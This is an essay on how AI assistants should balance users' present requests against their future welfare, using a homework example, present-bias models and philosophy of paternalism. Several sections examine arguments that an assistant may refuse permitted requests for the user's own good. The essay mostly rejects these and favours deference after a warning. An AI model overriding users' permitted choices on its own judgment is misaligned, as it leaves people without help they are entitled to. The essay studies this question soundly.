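# How AI assistants should weigh users' present wishes against their future welfare

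## How a user's wishes can conflict over time

Developers shape the behaviour of AI assistants partly by asking raters which of several replies they prefer, then training the model towards the preferred kind. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this works well where someone can judge a reply at once, as with code that either runs or does not. But people now also ask assistants about their money, health, habits and studies, where a reply can please the user but leave them worse off a month later. An assistant might do as the user asks, give every part of the user's life equal weight, or hold the user to an earlier decision.

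Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, called the balance between users' short-term wishes and their long-term well-being "one of the most important open questions" in the design of assistants. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, wrote that work is still needed to find out when short-term and long-term aims conflict and how to balance them. They criticised developers' narrow focus on users' immediate preferences, but did not want developers to replace those preferences with one fixed idea of what is good for people.

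### The Monday study case

A student has a problem set to do and an exam on the same material in a month. On Sunday, the student plans to work through the problems on Monday evening and tells the assistant to hold them to that plan. On Monday evening, the student is tired and asks the assistant to write the answers instead.

Monday's request is the student's present wish, meaning what a user asks for or chooses now. Sunday's instruction is an earlier commitment, meaning an earlier decision or instruction that the user meant to govern a later choice. The student also has a reflective preference, which is what they would want after calm and informed thought. Their future welfare is how well their life goes after this moment, on whatever theory of welfare one accepts, and here it depends largely on whether they know the material when the exam comes.

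The student's earlier commitment, informed preference and welfare can also conflict with one another. Suppose the student misread the syllabus on Sunday and planned to do problems on chapters that the exam leaves out. Keeping the commitment would mean doing those problems, but a calm and informed student would want to study something else. Or suppose an old friend is in town for one night only, and the student, after careful thought and with all the facts, chooses to see the friend and accept a lower mark. If welfare consists in getting what one would want on reflection, this choice doesn't reduce the student's welfare. But some theories count knowledge and achievement as good for a person whatever that person's attitude to them, and on those theories the student's life may have gone a little worse. The present wish can also agree with any of the other three. If the student has a fever on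 Monday, everyone, including the student who made the plan, might agree that the evening should be free.

An assistant has a user's current request and perhaps a record of an earlier instruction, but no record of what the user would prefer on reflection. Gabriel and colleagues describe this problem using the distinction between revealed preferences, which people show in their choices, and ideal preferences. They warned that an assistant with access only to revealed preferences may satisfy users' immediate goals at the expense of their long-term well-being.

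### Why the plan fails on Monday

On Sunday the student wants the session, and on Monday the student doesn't, although nothing about the homework or the exam has changed. Economists have a compact model of this. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) uses it to study saving, and *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) uses it to study procrastination. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed its form in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next.

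In the model, a person values a stream of good and bad experiences at

u(now) + β × the sum of δ^t × u(t),

where u(t) is how good or bad things are t periods from now, and the sum runs over every period after the present one. The steady discount factor, δ, is the constant rate at which value shrinks with each further period of delay. The present-bias factor, β, multiplies everything later than now, once, however much later it comes. A β of 1 means no present bias. Laibson drew an illustrative curve with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, which gives weights of 1 for now, about 0.59 for the next period, 0.59 again for the one after (it has lost only another hundredth) and 0.58 for the one after that. Nearly all the loss comes at the first step. Laibson called this "quasi-hyperbolic" discounting, because it imitates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people,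 steep at first and then much flatter.

Let the Monday session cost the student 10 units of effort and bring a benefit of 14 a month later. Take β = 0.6 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. The alternative, in which the assistant writes the answers, costs no effort and teaches nothing, so it counts as zero. On Sunday both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, and the student multiplies both by β:

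0.6 × (−10 + 14) = +2.4.

The session looks worth doing. On Monday evening the effort is happening now and counts in full, while the benefit is still a month off:

−10 + 0.6 × 14 = −1.6.

Now zero looks better. The student's β was 0.6 on both days, but the effort is now in the present, so β no longer reduces it.

With β at 0.6, the student would plan the session if the benefit exceeded 10, but would go through with it on Monday evening only if the benefit exceeded about 16.7. Between those figures, the student sincerely plans the session and then sincerely prefers to drop it. If the benefit stays at 14, the plan fails for any student whose β is below about 0.71. All these numbers are illustrative. O'Donoghue and Rabin motivate the model by appealing to common experience. Asked in February, they argue, almost anyone would choose seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April over eight hours on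 15 April, but when 1 April arrives, most people are apt to put the work off.

Steady impatience is easy to confuse with present bias, but it makes people care less about the future without making them abandon plans. A student with no present bias (β = 1) might discount so steeply that a benefit a month away keeps only 0.6 of its value. This student would also value the session at −1.6 on Monday, but would have valued it at roughly −1.6 on Sunday too, and so would never have planned it. The Sunday instruction is therefore informative, because a student who was merely impatient would have had no reason to give it.

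Discounting for risk, unlike discounting for time, reduces a benefit because it may never arrive. Even someone who gives every moment of life equal weight should do this. If there is a one-in-five chance that the university will cancel the exam, which would eliminate the benefit, the expected benefit is 11.2 and the session is worth 11.2 − 10 = +1.2 before any weighting for time. A student who drops the plan after hearing on Monday that the exam is off is responding to new information and need not have any present bias.

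### Users who foresee the problem and users who do not

Two people can be equally biased but differ in whether they know it. In this literature, a sophisticated person knows exactly what their β will be in the future, while a naive person with the same β today believes it will be 1 from tomorrow.

O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example in which someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films keep getting better, so the losses from missing them are 3, 5, 8 and 13. The report brings the same reward whenever it is written, and β is one half, so future losses count half as much as present ones. A person without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday. The naive person compares a loss of 3 now with half of 5 next week, which is 2.5, and goes to the cinema expecting to write the report a week later. They put it off again the next week (5 against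 4) and the week after (8 against 6.5), so they write it on the last Saturday and miss the best film. The sophisticated person predicts the third-week delay. In the second week they know that waiting would mean missing the last film, a loss of 13 that they weigh as 6.5 against today's 5, so they write the report that week.

Foresight does not always help. If the person instead has a coupon for just one of the four films, the pleasure comes at once and the difficulty is waiting. The naive person holds out until the third Saturday, wrongly believing that they will wait for the best film, and takes the one worth 8. The sophisticated person expects to give in on the third Saturday, sees that this makes it pointless to hold out on the second, and by the same reasoning takes the worst film on the first. If that is right, an assistant that convinces users they are bound to give in to a temptation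 could make them give in sooner. A binding arrangement would help the sophisticated person, who would gladly commit on the first Saturday to one of the last two films, which are better.

Only people with some sophistication want to be bound. A fully naive student assumes on Sunday that studying will seem as worthwhile on Monday as it does now, and sees no point in telling the assistant anything. Most people are presumably in between. In the MIT lecture *Time Preferences (Applications) I*, Schilbach gives the example of a person whose β is 0.6 but who believes it is 0.8. In the study case, this person expects the session to be worth −10 + 0.8 × 14 = +1.2 on Monday. They know they have a weakness but think it is too slight to matter this time, so they don't ask for help.

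A student who believes their β is 0.7 is in some ways worse placed. This student expects the session to be worth −0.2 on Monday, and so might arrange a small penalty for skipping it, say 1 unit. But the session's true value on Monday is −1.6, so the student skips it anyway, incurs the penalty, and ends up worse off than if they had arranged nothing. Schilbach makes this point more generally: people who underestimate their self-control problem may choose commitments too weak to work.

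On Monday evening, when the only choice is whether to study, the naive student and the sophisticated one both want to skip the session, since both value it at −1.6. But the sophisticated student left the assistant an instruction on Sunday, whereas for the naive student the assistant has only Monday's request to go on.

### Three policies for the assistant

Deference means carrying out the user's present wish, with or without a warning. A deferring assistant writes the answers on Monday, perhaps after mentioning the exam.

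Temporal neutrality is the view that the timing of a benefit or harm within a life does not in itself affect its importance. An assistant that applied it would count the effort and the benefit at face value, −10 + 14 = +4, and favour the session. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* describes the view as a rare point of agreement between leading Kantians and utilitarians, and cites John Rawls's endorsement of Henry Sidgwick on it. Economists who study present bias often adopt something close to it when they have to say which outcome is better for a person. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge welfare from an imagined earlier moment, when the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods equally. They admit that such comparisons are problematic in principle, since the person's own preferences conflict from one day to the next. One could instead call an outcome better only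 if the person prefers it at every moment, but then the student's reluctance on a single evening would rule out any verdict. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the longer view because it seems natural to them when the problem is day-to-day self-control, which is a reasonable judgment but doesn't follow from the model.

The remaining policy is to hold the user to the earlier commitment. The assistant declines to write the answers because the student told it on Sunday to keep them to the plan. It does not try to work out whether declining is better for the student's welfare.

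In the exam example as first described, neutrality and the commitment both favour studying. When δ is 1, Sunday's valuation is the neutral sum multiplied by β (0.6 × 4), so a plan made before any of the costs or benefits have begun always agrees with neutrality. The two can differ only if the facts change after the plan is made. Suppose that on Monday morning the university makes the exam optional and the benefit of studying falls from 14 to 8.

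| | Exam required (benefit 14) | Exam optional (benefit 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of studying as seen from Sunday | +2.4 | −1.2 |
| Value as seen on Monday | −1.6 | −5.2 |
| Value with every moment counted equally | +4 | −2 |
| Deference | Write the answers | Write the answers |
| Temporal neutrality | Favour studying | Release the student |
| Literal commitment rule | Hold to studying | Hold to studying |

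Under both deference and neutrality, the assistant now lets the student skip the session, though for different reasons. Under a literal commitment rule, it holds the student to the plan, even though the student would never have made it on Sunday had they known (−1.2). The assistant could interpret the instruction by its purpose and let the student go, but then it has to judge what the purpose was, and a tired student will argue for an interpretation that lets them stop. The policies also give different results when there is no commitment. A naive student left no instruction on Sunday, so the commitment rule doesn't apply, while neutrality still favours the session if the benefit is 14.

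Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach may object but has to give reasons, and the user can always overrule it. The concierge simply defers to the user. The coach is harder to classify, because a student who picks it on Sunday may overrule it on Monday. If the student values the session at −1.6 on Monday, they can still get the answers, one step later. The extra step may still be useful, since it gives the student a reason to reconsider.

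People's ability to undo their own commitments is an old problem. Laibson left forced-saving contracts out of his model partly because savers would later renegotiate them. Schilbach told his students that he had put money on meeting his deadlines, with a friend as referee, and then offered the friend dinner to let him off. An assistant that always obeys the latest instruction would release users from their commitments even more easily, because they would only have to ask.

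### When a refusal counts as paternalism

If the assistant refuses, for the student's own good, to write the answers, the student may well call it paternalistic. Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. Gerald Dworkin's "Paternalism", in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a stricter analysis. On this analysis, an act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will promote their welfare, interests, values or good.

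The study case doesn't clearly meet any of the three conditions. A refusal to help can qualify because the definition covers omissions, but it doesn't obviously interfere with the student's liberty, since they can write the answers themselves or open a different assistant. Dworkin calls this condition the trickiest of the three. The student gave consent on Sunday and withdrew it on Monday, and the definition does not settle which day counts. The assistant's motive also matters. If it refuses in order to uphold the university's ban on ghostwritten homework, the refusal isn't paternalistic, even if the student benefits.

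Soft paternalism is limited to choices that are not sufficiently voluntary. In the usual example, from John Stuart Mill, someone is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody present speaks a language they understand. A soft paternalist would hold them back just long enough to find out whether they know about the damage, and would let them cross if they know and still want to. Arneson (1998) states the same limit in *Paternalism*, requiring that the person did not choose the action "in a substantially voluntary way". Hard paternalism overrides even fully voluntary choices, so a hard paternalist might stop the person even if they know about the damage and still want to cross.

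Dworkin's entry distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only when people choose means likely to defeat their own ends, such as when a student who badly wants to pass asks for answers that will teach them nothing. A strong paternalist would also interfere when the student does not care about passing, believing that the student should care.

Temporal neutrality is a view about what matters in a life, and an assistant can accept it without being a hard paternalist. It could tell the student that the session is worth the evening, and then write the answers on request. A softly paternalist assistant would also check that the student remembers the exam and knows what it covers, and would hold off only if something had made the request less than voluntary. People disagree about whether present bias can do that. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that the economist George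 Akerlof treated procrastination as a kind of illusion in which today's costs seem larger than they are in a person's true preferences. On that view, Monday's request rests on a mistake. But one could also say that the student knows all the facts, is tired, and would rather not study.

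## The case for doing what the user asks now

A deferring assistant would write the tired student's answers on Monday evening. One could defend this by arguing that the student probably knows best, or has the right to decide even when wrong. One could also argue that probably nobody can tell which of the student's conflicting preferences is the true one, or that it is risky for a single assistant to steer millions of people. Some of these arguments are stronger than others, and none supports doing whatever the user asks in every case.

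### Who knows the user best

John Stuart Mill thought people should have the final say over what concerns only themselves, partly because even an ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can and cares more about how their life turns out. An outsider has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. Mill concluded that the mistakes people make against advice do less harm than letting others force them to do what those others think is good for them. He did not object to people offering advice, even when it was unwelcome.

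This argument depends on facts that might change once an assistant has years of someone's messages and purchases. People don't always understand their own wishes. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) concludes that people misjudge what makes them want help with email. It suggests that they cite urgency because urgent emails are easier to remember and because wanting to avoid mental effort sounds less professional.

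Predicting regret is harder than this might suggest. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people for a week and asked them about regret after 1,445 social media sessions. A model then tried to predict regret from phone activity and smartwatch readings taken before each session. Given one session that a person regretted more than usual and one that they regretted less, the model identified the more regretted session about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 70% for only 5 of the 19 people who could be tested individually. The best predictor of regret was the gap between how long people had meant to spend and how long they did spend, and phones and watches can't detect what someone meant to do. An assistant could ask, but then it would be relying on the user's own knowledge, much as Mill would expect.

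Knowing some facts about a person may do little to help predict what they will choose. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data on 1,396 people who said what they valued in AI responses and then rated thousands of responses. Personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model improved them by 1.11 points. These were choices between chatbot replies, and a short survey reveals much less about a person than years of history, so a future assistant could do far better.

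Memory can also make an assistant overconfident. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as term or whole life insurance. With neutral memories, the models decided for the user without explaining the trade-off in only 0–3% of answers. When the memory held only a preference for short answers, the rate rose to 38% for Gemini and 33% for DeepSeek, even though that preference is no evidence of which insurance a person needs.

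If an assistant does come to know better than the user, it can usually tell them what it knows. It might point out that the student asked for answers on each of the last four Mondays and regretted it every time. A naive student, who expects to study tomorrow instead, lacks this information. Once told, they know what the assistant knows as well as what they already knew. Superior knowledge is a good reason to warn people, but it supports overriding them only if they can't take the warning in, or if they take it in and still choose badly. Mill's appeal to knowledge doesn't help much in the latter case, because a student who knows about the exam and their own record may still want the evening off.

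### A right to make mistakes

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that personal sovereignty gives people the right to decide matters that affect only themselves. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes him as saying of a rash person's life that "it belongs to him and to no one else". This right doesn't depend on choosing well, so it would hold even against an assistant that predicted regret perfectly. But the choice must be voluntary enough, and Feinberg demanded more voluntariness when the possible harm was greater or harder to reverse.

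Sovereignty gives the present self a great deal of power over the future one. Arneson imagines young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. If their choice is voluntary enough, a follower of Feinberg would not count their later regret as a reason to stop them. The same would hold for a student who knowingly accepts a lower mark next month in exchange for a free evening.

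Arneson considers an absolute right of this kind "fanaticism". A law requiring seat belts and a theocracy that dictates every important choice are both paternalistic, but the seat belt law hardly affects anyone's control over their own life. Arneson thinks we should interfere if a very slight interference would prevent an enormous harm. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, objects that Feinberg's doctrine stops a person's own good from counting at all as a reason to limit their liberty. Concern for self-government can even favour some interference. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, summarises Gerald Dworkin's view as roughly that restrictions may be justified if they improve a person's ability to lead a rationally ordered life.

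Feinberg's defenders could reply that his standard of voluntariness already handles most of the frightening cases, since people about to ruin themselves are rarely calm and well informed. In the remaining cases, they could treat sovereignty as a strong right that a terrible enough outcome can override. I think this is the better position. It still protects the right to choose of the student, who risks one bad mark, though it gives less protection to that of someone who wants to send their whole pension to a stranger tonight.

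However, on Feinberg's view, sovereignty includes the power to bind oneself, so a person's past voluntary choice can rightfully limit what they may choose now. The argument from sovereignty therefore shows that the student, rather than the assistant, should decide, but it does not settle whether Sunday's decision or Monday's should count.

### Which preference is the true one

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* that an inconsistency between preferences does not show which one is mistaken. The student valued the study session at +2.4 on Sunday and −1.6 on Monday. Changing Sunday's plan would remove this conflict as easily as changing Monday's choice. In *Inclusive Rationality and Paternalism*, Whitman and Rizzo (2021) complain that behavioural economists who find such a conflict then side with one preference, usually the more socially approved one.

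People may have good reasons for changing their minds. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, describe people as negotiating between a desire to indulge and a desire to wait, with no correct answer fixed in advance. Someone may also discover, when the time comes, that a plan's downsides are greater than they expected. Rizzo and Whitman concede that repeatedly making and breaking the same plan could be a sign that a person is failing to learn.

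Robert Sugden, another economist, makes a related argument in *The Community of Advantage*. He thinks many of his colleagues picture a person as an "inner rational agent" inside an error-prone psychological shell, and try to work out what the inner agent wants. But psychologists have found no such agent. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden argues that even people's sense of what matters in life depends on context. If so, asking the student to think about their deeper values may just produce another answer that depends on when and how they are asked.

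Sugden discusses an experiment in which people valued the same investment twice, once described by its final payout and once by its rate of return. The researchers treated the payout valuation as correct for people who misunderstood compound interest. Sugden objects that the two descriptions are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. I find this example less convincing than his general point, because a saver who can't work out the payout from the rate seems to be missing something relevant. Sugden accepts that correcting for mistakes may be fine in simple cases, such as when someone picks a box of pears because they misremember it as holding bananas.

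Grüne-Yanoff (2021), in *Boosts*, replies to Rizzo and Whitman that if, as their view allows, people can change their goals at any time and no goal has to fit with the others, then no choice can count as a mistake by people's own standards. He also thinks that a reversal caused only by the passage of time is bad for the person because it frustrates them, prevents them from carrying out long-term plans, and makes it harder for others to cooperate with them.

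Whitman and Rizzo reply that they are agnostic. They don't claim that every choice is best for the chooser, only that outsiders usually can't prove otherwise. I think Grüne-Yanoff is right that repeated reversals are harmful. But a student who never planned to study would also avoid reversals, so that harm alone doesn't show that Sunday's preference should take priority.

Agnosticism gives no reason to favour Monday's preference either. If neither preference is the true one, an assistant that writes the answers has still favoured Monday's. Deference needs a further reason to let the person choosing now decide, and sovereignty is the obvious candidate. Grüne-Yanoff would rather have outsiders offer "boosts", which build skills that people can then use or ignore. An assistant could teach the student to plan realistic study sessions without deciding how much studying is worth.

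### One assistant and millions of users

If a developer trains an assistant to favour health over pleasure, or achievement over leisure, that judgment can affect millions of people, whereas a friend with odd ideas about the good life can misguide only a few. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define flourishing, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. Mill feared that a majority which interfered in private life would probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. A company's view of the good life could lead to similar interference, even though no one voted for it.

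One objection is that deference is also a policy, so its mistakes multiply too. Suppose ten million students ask for homework answers and it would be better to refuse nine million of them. Helping everyone would then be a mistake in nine million cases, compared with one million for refusing everyone. The number of users makes the choice of policy matter more, but it doesn't show which policy is better.

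Still, I think the argument has some force, because when an assistant defers, people with different aims get different results and can learn from one another's successes and mistakes. When it steers everyone towards one ideal, fewer people live differently, so an error in that ideal is harder to notice. Deference loses some of this advantage when users share a bias. In a market crash, for instance, an assistant that carries out every panicked request to sell will also push many people in the same direction.

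### When the wish comes from the assistant

All these arguments assume that the wish is the user's own. But the student may have asked for a study schedule, then accepted the assistant's offer to write the answers instead. Deferring to that choice would partly mean deferring to the assistant's own suggestion.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tells reviewers how to spot this sort of influence in conversations. They check whether the assistant introduced a value the user had not endorsed or reflected one the user had already expressed. They also look for users who repeatedly ask what to do and accept the answer. A final veto may not be enough to keep the user in control, as *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues about assistants that rely on a user's history. The user also needs to be able to change an earlier direction.

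Having helped to create a wish is not a reason for the assistant to override it, because that would only add more influence. It is better to undo the influence as far as possible by setting out the alternatives fairly and asking what the user wants from the evening. Friends and advertisers shape wishes too, but the assistant has a special responsibility for the ones it suggested.

Doing something for a person also differs from leaving them alone. Mill and Feinberg mostly wanted to limit coercion, and Feinberg's principle covers only criminal law. As Arneson notes, Feinberg even allowed governments to tax cigarettes to discourage smoking. A right to skip studying doesn't obviously include a right to have somebody else write the answers. This is a serious gap in the case for deference, though it narrows as people come to depend on assistants. If an assistant manages someone's accounts and the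 person has no other way to sell a stock before the market closes, its refusal may prevent the sale.

### When help becomes unjustified paternalism

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a formal way to judge such refusals. They build on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which concerns what people are able to do and be. Q is the set of ways of living open to a person, given their resources, abilities and society. Q* is the part of Q in which they stay above a basic minimum in areas such as health and practical reason. A function v scores each option on every goal in the person's considered life plan, while u represents any other preference, such as a passing desire.

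One option beats another if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. M(Q, v) is the set of options that nothing in Q beats. The model permits an interaction only if

1. Q* still contains at least one option afterwards, and
2. for every option in M(Q, v), the person still has an option that scores at least as high on every goal.

Suppose the student's goals are learning and friendship, scored in that order, and the assistant's help is part of what they can count on. An evening of study scores (3, 0), television with ghostwritten answers scores (1, 0), and seeing an old friend with ghostwritten answers scores (1, 3). A refusal that removes only the television evening passes the second condition, because study is better for learning and no worse for friendship. A refusal that also removes the evening with the friend fails, because study scores lower on friendship.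 But if the student's considered goals include rest, television may score a point there that study doesn't, and then removing it fails too. The assistant therefore has to know which goals belong in v, which is Mill's problem again.

The model also leaves out part of why present bias is a problem. Writing the answers adds an option and removes none, so it meets both conditions, even though a tempting option can leave a present-biased person worse off. London and Heidari assess people's options before they choose, treat v as fixed, and leave changes over a lifetime for later work.

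They do allow some paternalism. In their example, someone deep in conversation boards a downtown train when they meant to go uptown, and a friend pulls them off. They consider this justified if the friend knows what the person would choose if well informed, the person is missing a relevant fact, there is no time to tell them, and the interference is proportionate to the risk. If any condition fails, the interference is unjustified.

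An assistant that refused to write the homework would usually fail at least one of these conditions. The student probably knows about the exam, and if not, the assistant can mention it. London and Heidari give other examples that fit the conditions less neatly, such as software that a person installs before drinking to stop themselves from sending messages later. In that case, the person's earlier consent seems to be the main justification for blocking the messages.

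### How far deference should go

Always deferring is hard to defend because it would require an assistant to carry out requests that rest on a simple mistake, or that the assistant talked the user into making. Neither Mill's appeal to knowledge nor Feinberg's appeal to voluntary choice supports doing so.

Deferring to the user after a warning works much better, and the written rules for a model in *SIGMA* (2026) follow this policy. The user benefits from the assistant's knowledge and still makes the decision. A mistaken warning also does less damage than a mistaken refusal, even across millions of users. The policy's main weakness is that a warning may not help a student who already knows everything in it.

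I think a narrow exception for grave and irreversible harm is also justified. Suppose a caller claiming to be from the bank has persuaded a user to transfer their life savings abroad. Delaying the transfer for a day would do little harm if the caller is genuine, and may save all the money if not. The case for delaying a panic sale of shares is less clear, because the user can buy them back, though perhaps at a higher price, and waiting could also be costly. Missing an evening of study is not nearly serious enough to qualify. The assistant should mention the exam and then write the answers, unless Sunday's instruction is still binding despite Monday's request.

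## The case for giving every moment of a user's life equal weight

An assistant that warns the student about the exam has already judged that studying tonight would probably be better for them than taking the evening off. It can make that judgment using temporal neutrality, the principle that next month's benefit counts as much as tonight's effort. This principle works well for deciding what is better for someone, but it gives an assistant much less authority to act on that judgment than it might seem to.

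### What neutrality requires

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." The philosopher David Brink quotes and defends him in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010). An assistant that followed the principle in its simplest form would choose the action with the greatest value of

w(1) + w(2) + … + w(T),

where w(t) is the user's expected welfare in period t and T is the last period of the user's life. In the terms of the β–δ model, both discount factors are 1.

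A neutral assistant could still treat some periods differently from others. Sidgwick allowed that a week ten years from now could matter more than this one if the person will be capable of greater happiness by then. By the same reasoning, an assistant might advise someone to take a walking holiday at 40 rather than 80 because they would enjoy it more. Neutrality also leaves open what welfare is. An assistant that counted only pleasure might score the study session lower than one that also counted knowledge, even if both gave every date the same weight.

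Adding up the welfare of each period is open to question. David Velleman denies in *Well-Being and Time* that the value of a life must equal the sum of the values of its parts. One might think that a life that starts badly and ends well is better than one with the same moments in reverse order. Brink does not defend this view, but he considers it compatible with neutrality, because the order then matters only through its effect on the whole life. One could also care equally about every period without maximising the total. Suppose one spending plan gives a person welfare of 9 while working and 3 in retirement, and another gives 5 and 6. The first plan has the higher total, 12 to 11, but someone who wanted the worst period to be as good as possible would choose the second.

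### From prudence to enforcement

John Rawls rejected utilitarianism partly because it treats many people as if they were one. It can impose an uncompensated loss on one person to give someone else a larger gain. Yet Rawls accepted trading a smaller loss for a larger gain within a single life. Brink explains that compensation is automatic in that case because the person who makes the sacrifice also receives the benefit, as when a student gives up Monday evening to study and later passes the exam.

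The argument for a neutral assistant then runs as follows:

1. The date of a benefit does not in itself affect how much it adds to a person's life.
2. Someone who accepts a loss now for a larger gain later is compensated, because the same person receives the gain.
3. The student therefore has good reason to study on Monday.
4. An assistant should try to do what is best for its user.
5. The assistant therefore has good reason to favour studying.
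6. The assistant may therefore refuse to write the answers, even though the student has asked for them.

One objection to the claim about compensation is that Monday's student does the work and only next month's student benefits. Brink replies that if we divide a person into stages, it is hard to find a principled reason to stop before we reach single instants, and nothing that exists for only an instant can act or be repaid. Many of the best things in life, such as finishing a long project, are also possible only for someone who exists over time.

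Even if that reply succeeds, the final step does not follow. Someone who is compensated for a sacrifice can't complain that it was made for somebody else's benefit, but can still object that somebody else made the decision. Brink draws on a passage in which Robert Nozick describes people who choose to accept some pain for a greater benefit to themselves. Nozick then says of sacrifices for other people that "no one is entitled to force this upon him", but this doesn't imply that others may force a sacrifice on someone who will benefit from it. A dentist who is right that a patient needs a filling still needs the patient's consent.

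Brink also quotes Adam Smith, who imagined an impartial spectator viewing a person's present and future from nearly the same distance. The spectator isn't worn out by the person's work, so he approves when the person gives up present ease for something better later. An assistant is in a similar position on Monday evening, since it isn't tired. But Smith's spectator approves of this self-command without imposing it.

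In Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler’s stance on time neutrality* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen suggests another way to limit the principle. Perhaps neutrality should govern impersonal judgments about social welfare but need not govern people's own choices. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant would then count every period of users' lives equally, while the assistant itself could respect each user's impatience. This division is attractive but unstable, because if the version that refuses to do homework produced more total welfare, the developer would have a neutral reason to release it and would then have to ask whether it may impose that version on students who want the other.

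### A student who is impatient every day

The student in the earlier examples has a β of 0.6, so they plan the session on Sunday and drop it on Monday. A steadily impatient student with no present bias (β = 1) might always halve the value of anything a month away. The benefit of 14 then counts as 7, so the session is worth −10 + 7 = −3 on Monday and almost the same on Sunday, and this student never plans it.

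| | Present-biased student | Steadily impatient student |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the session on Sunday | +2.4 | −3 |
| Value on Monday | −1.6 | −3 |
| Value with present bias removed | +4 | −3 |
| Value with every moment counted equally | +4 | +4 |

Removing present bias means setting β to 1 and leaving the person's other preferences unchanged. This gives the same answer as neutrality for the present-biased student but changes nothing for the impatient one. An assistant that still insisted that the impatient student study would be replacing the student's attitude to time with its own.

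When the assistant urges the present-biased student to study, it can appeal to what that student wanted on Sunday, but it has no such support with the impatient student. It might predict that the impatient student will regret the free evening when the exam comes, but that is weak evidence that they should study. By then the effort of studying would be in the past and only its benefit would remain, so the student might wish they had studied even if the session had taken 20 units of effort for a benefit of 14, which neutrality would count as a net loss (−20 + 14 = −6).

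The assistant could also be wrong about why the student halves the benefit. The student may think there is an even chance of leaving the course before the exam, and neutrality allows discounting for that kind of risk. The assistant can't tell impatience from doubt by looking only at the student's choices, so it should ask. It can also say, as a friend might, that it thinks the student is giving next month too little weight. If the student understands this and still wants the evening off, neutrality is a reason for the assistant to disagree, but not to refuse to help.

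### Parfit on weakening connections

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, denied that a rational person must care equally about every part of their future. He thought that what matters in survival is two psychological relations, connectedness and continuity, and not some deeper fact of identity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. A woman of 70 may remember little of what she did at 30 and share few of the aims she had then, yet an unbroken chain links her to her younger self. Parfit argued that since connectedness is one of our reasons to care about our own future, it can't be irrational to care less when there will be much less connectedness. On this view, someone facing a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years may rationally care less about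 the later one.

Parfit's discount does not help the impatient student, because it depends on connectedness, not on time itself. He noted that our links to ourselves next month are nearly as close as our links to ourselves tomorrow. If the student therefore gave next month an illustrative weight of 0.98, the session would still be worth −10 + 0.98 × 14 = +3.7. The discount could matter much more to a 25-year-old deciding whether to save for a pension.

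Brink objects that Parfit's view would give an addict less reason to recover if recovery involved becoming a very different person. He adds that people who change themselves remain connected to who they were, because their earlier choices produced the change. He also argues that an account of personal identity must rest on continuity, which need not fade as connectedness does. This last argument is weaker against Parfit, who denied that identity is what matters.

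They also disagree about whether all parts of a life deserve equal weight just because they are equally parts of it. Parfit pointed out that the birds outside his window are his relatives in the same sense as his cousins, but this doesn't entitle them to an equal share of his estate. Brink answers that the comparison treats the life as the property of the present self. If it belongs to the whole person, it is more like family property, to which every member has an equal claim. This is Brink's best reply, but it assumes that the whole person is the one whose reasons count, which a follower of Parfit could dispute.

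An assistant may not need to settle whether Parfit is right. Even if weak psychological connectedness gives a 25-year-old a reason to care less about the pensioner they will become, the assistant doesn't share that reason, because it has no memories or intentions that tie it more closely to the user at 25 than at 70. It can accept that the user's lesser concern is rational and still count the pensioner's welfare in full when it explains what saving would achieve.

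### When imprudence is a wrong

Parfit thought that neglecting one's future self could be morally wrong even when it isn't irrational. He considered a boy who takes up smoking, hardly caring that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. If the boy's weak connection to his future self makes his discount rate defensible, we can't call him irrational. But the same weak connection makes the harm more like harm to someone else, and future selves, Parfit wrote, "have no vote". He thought we could call what the boy does wrong either because it makes the world worse overall or because the boy has special obligations to his future self, like those of a parent to a child.

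Parfit saw that this strengthens the case for paternalism. Someone who is merely being irrational can reply that it is their own affair, and Parfit granted this reply some force. But we generally believe we may prevent serious wrongdoing, so he concluded that if great imprudence is seriously wrong, we should prevent it, even by coercion. He exempted minor wrongs and admitted that two familiar objections remain: people do better to learn from their own mistakes, and it is harder for others to know that these are mistakes.

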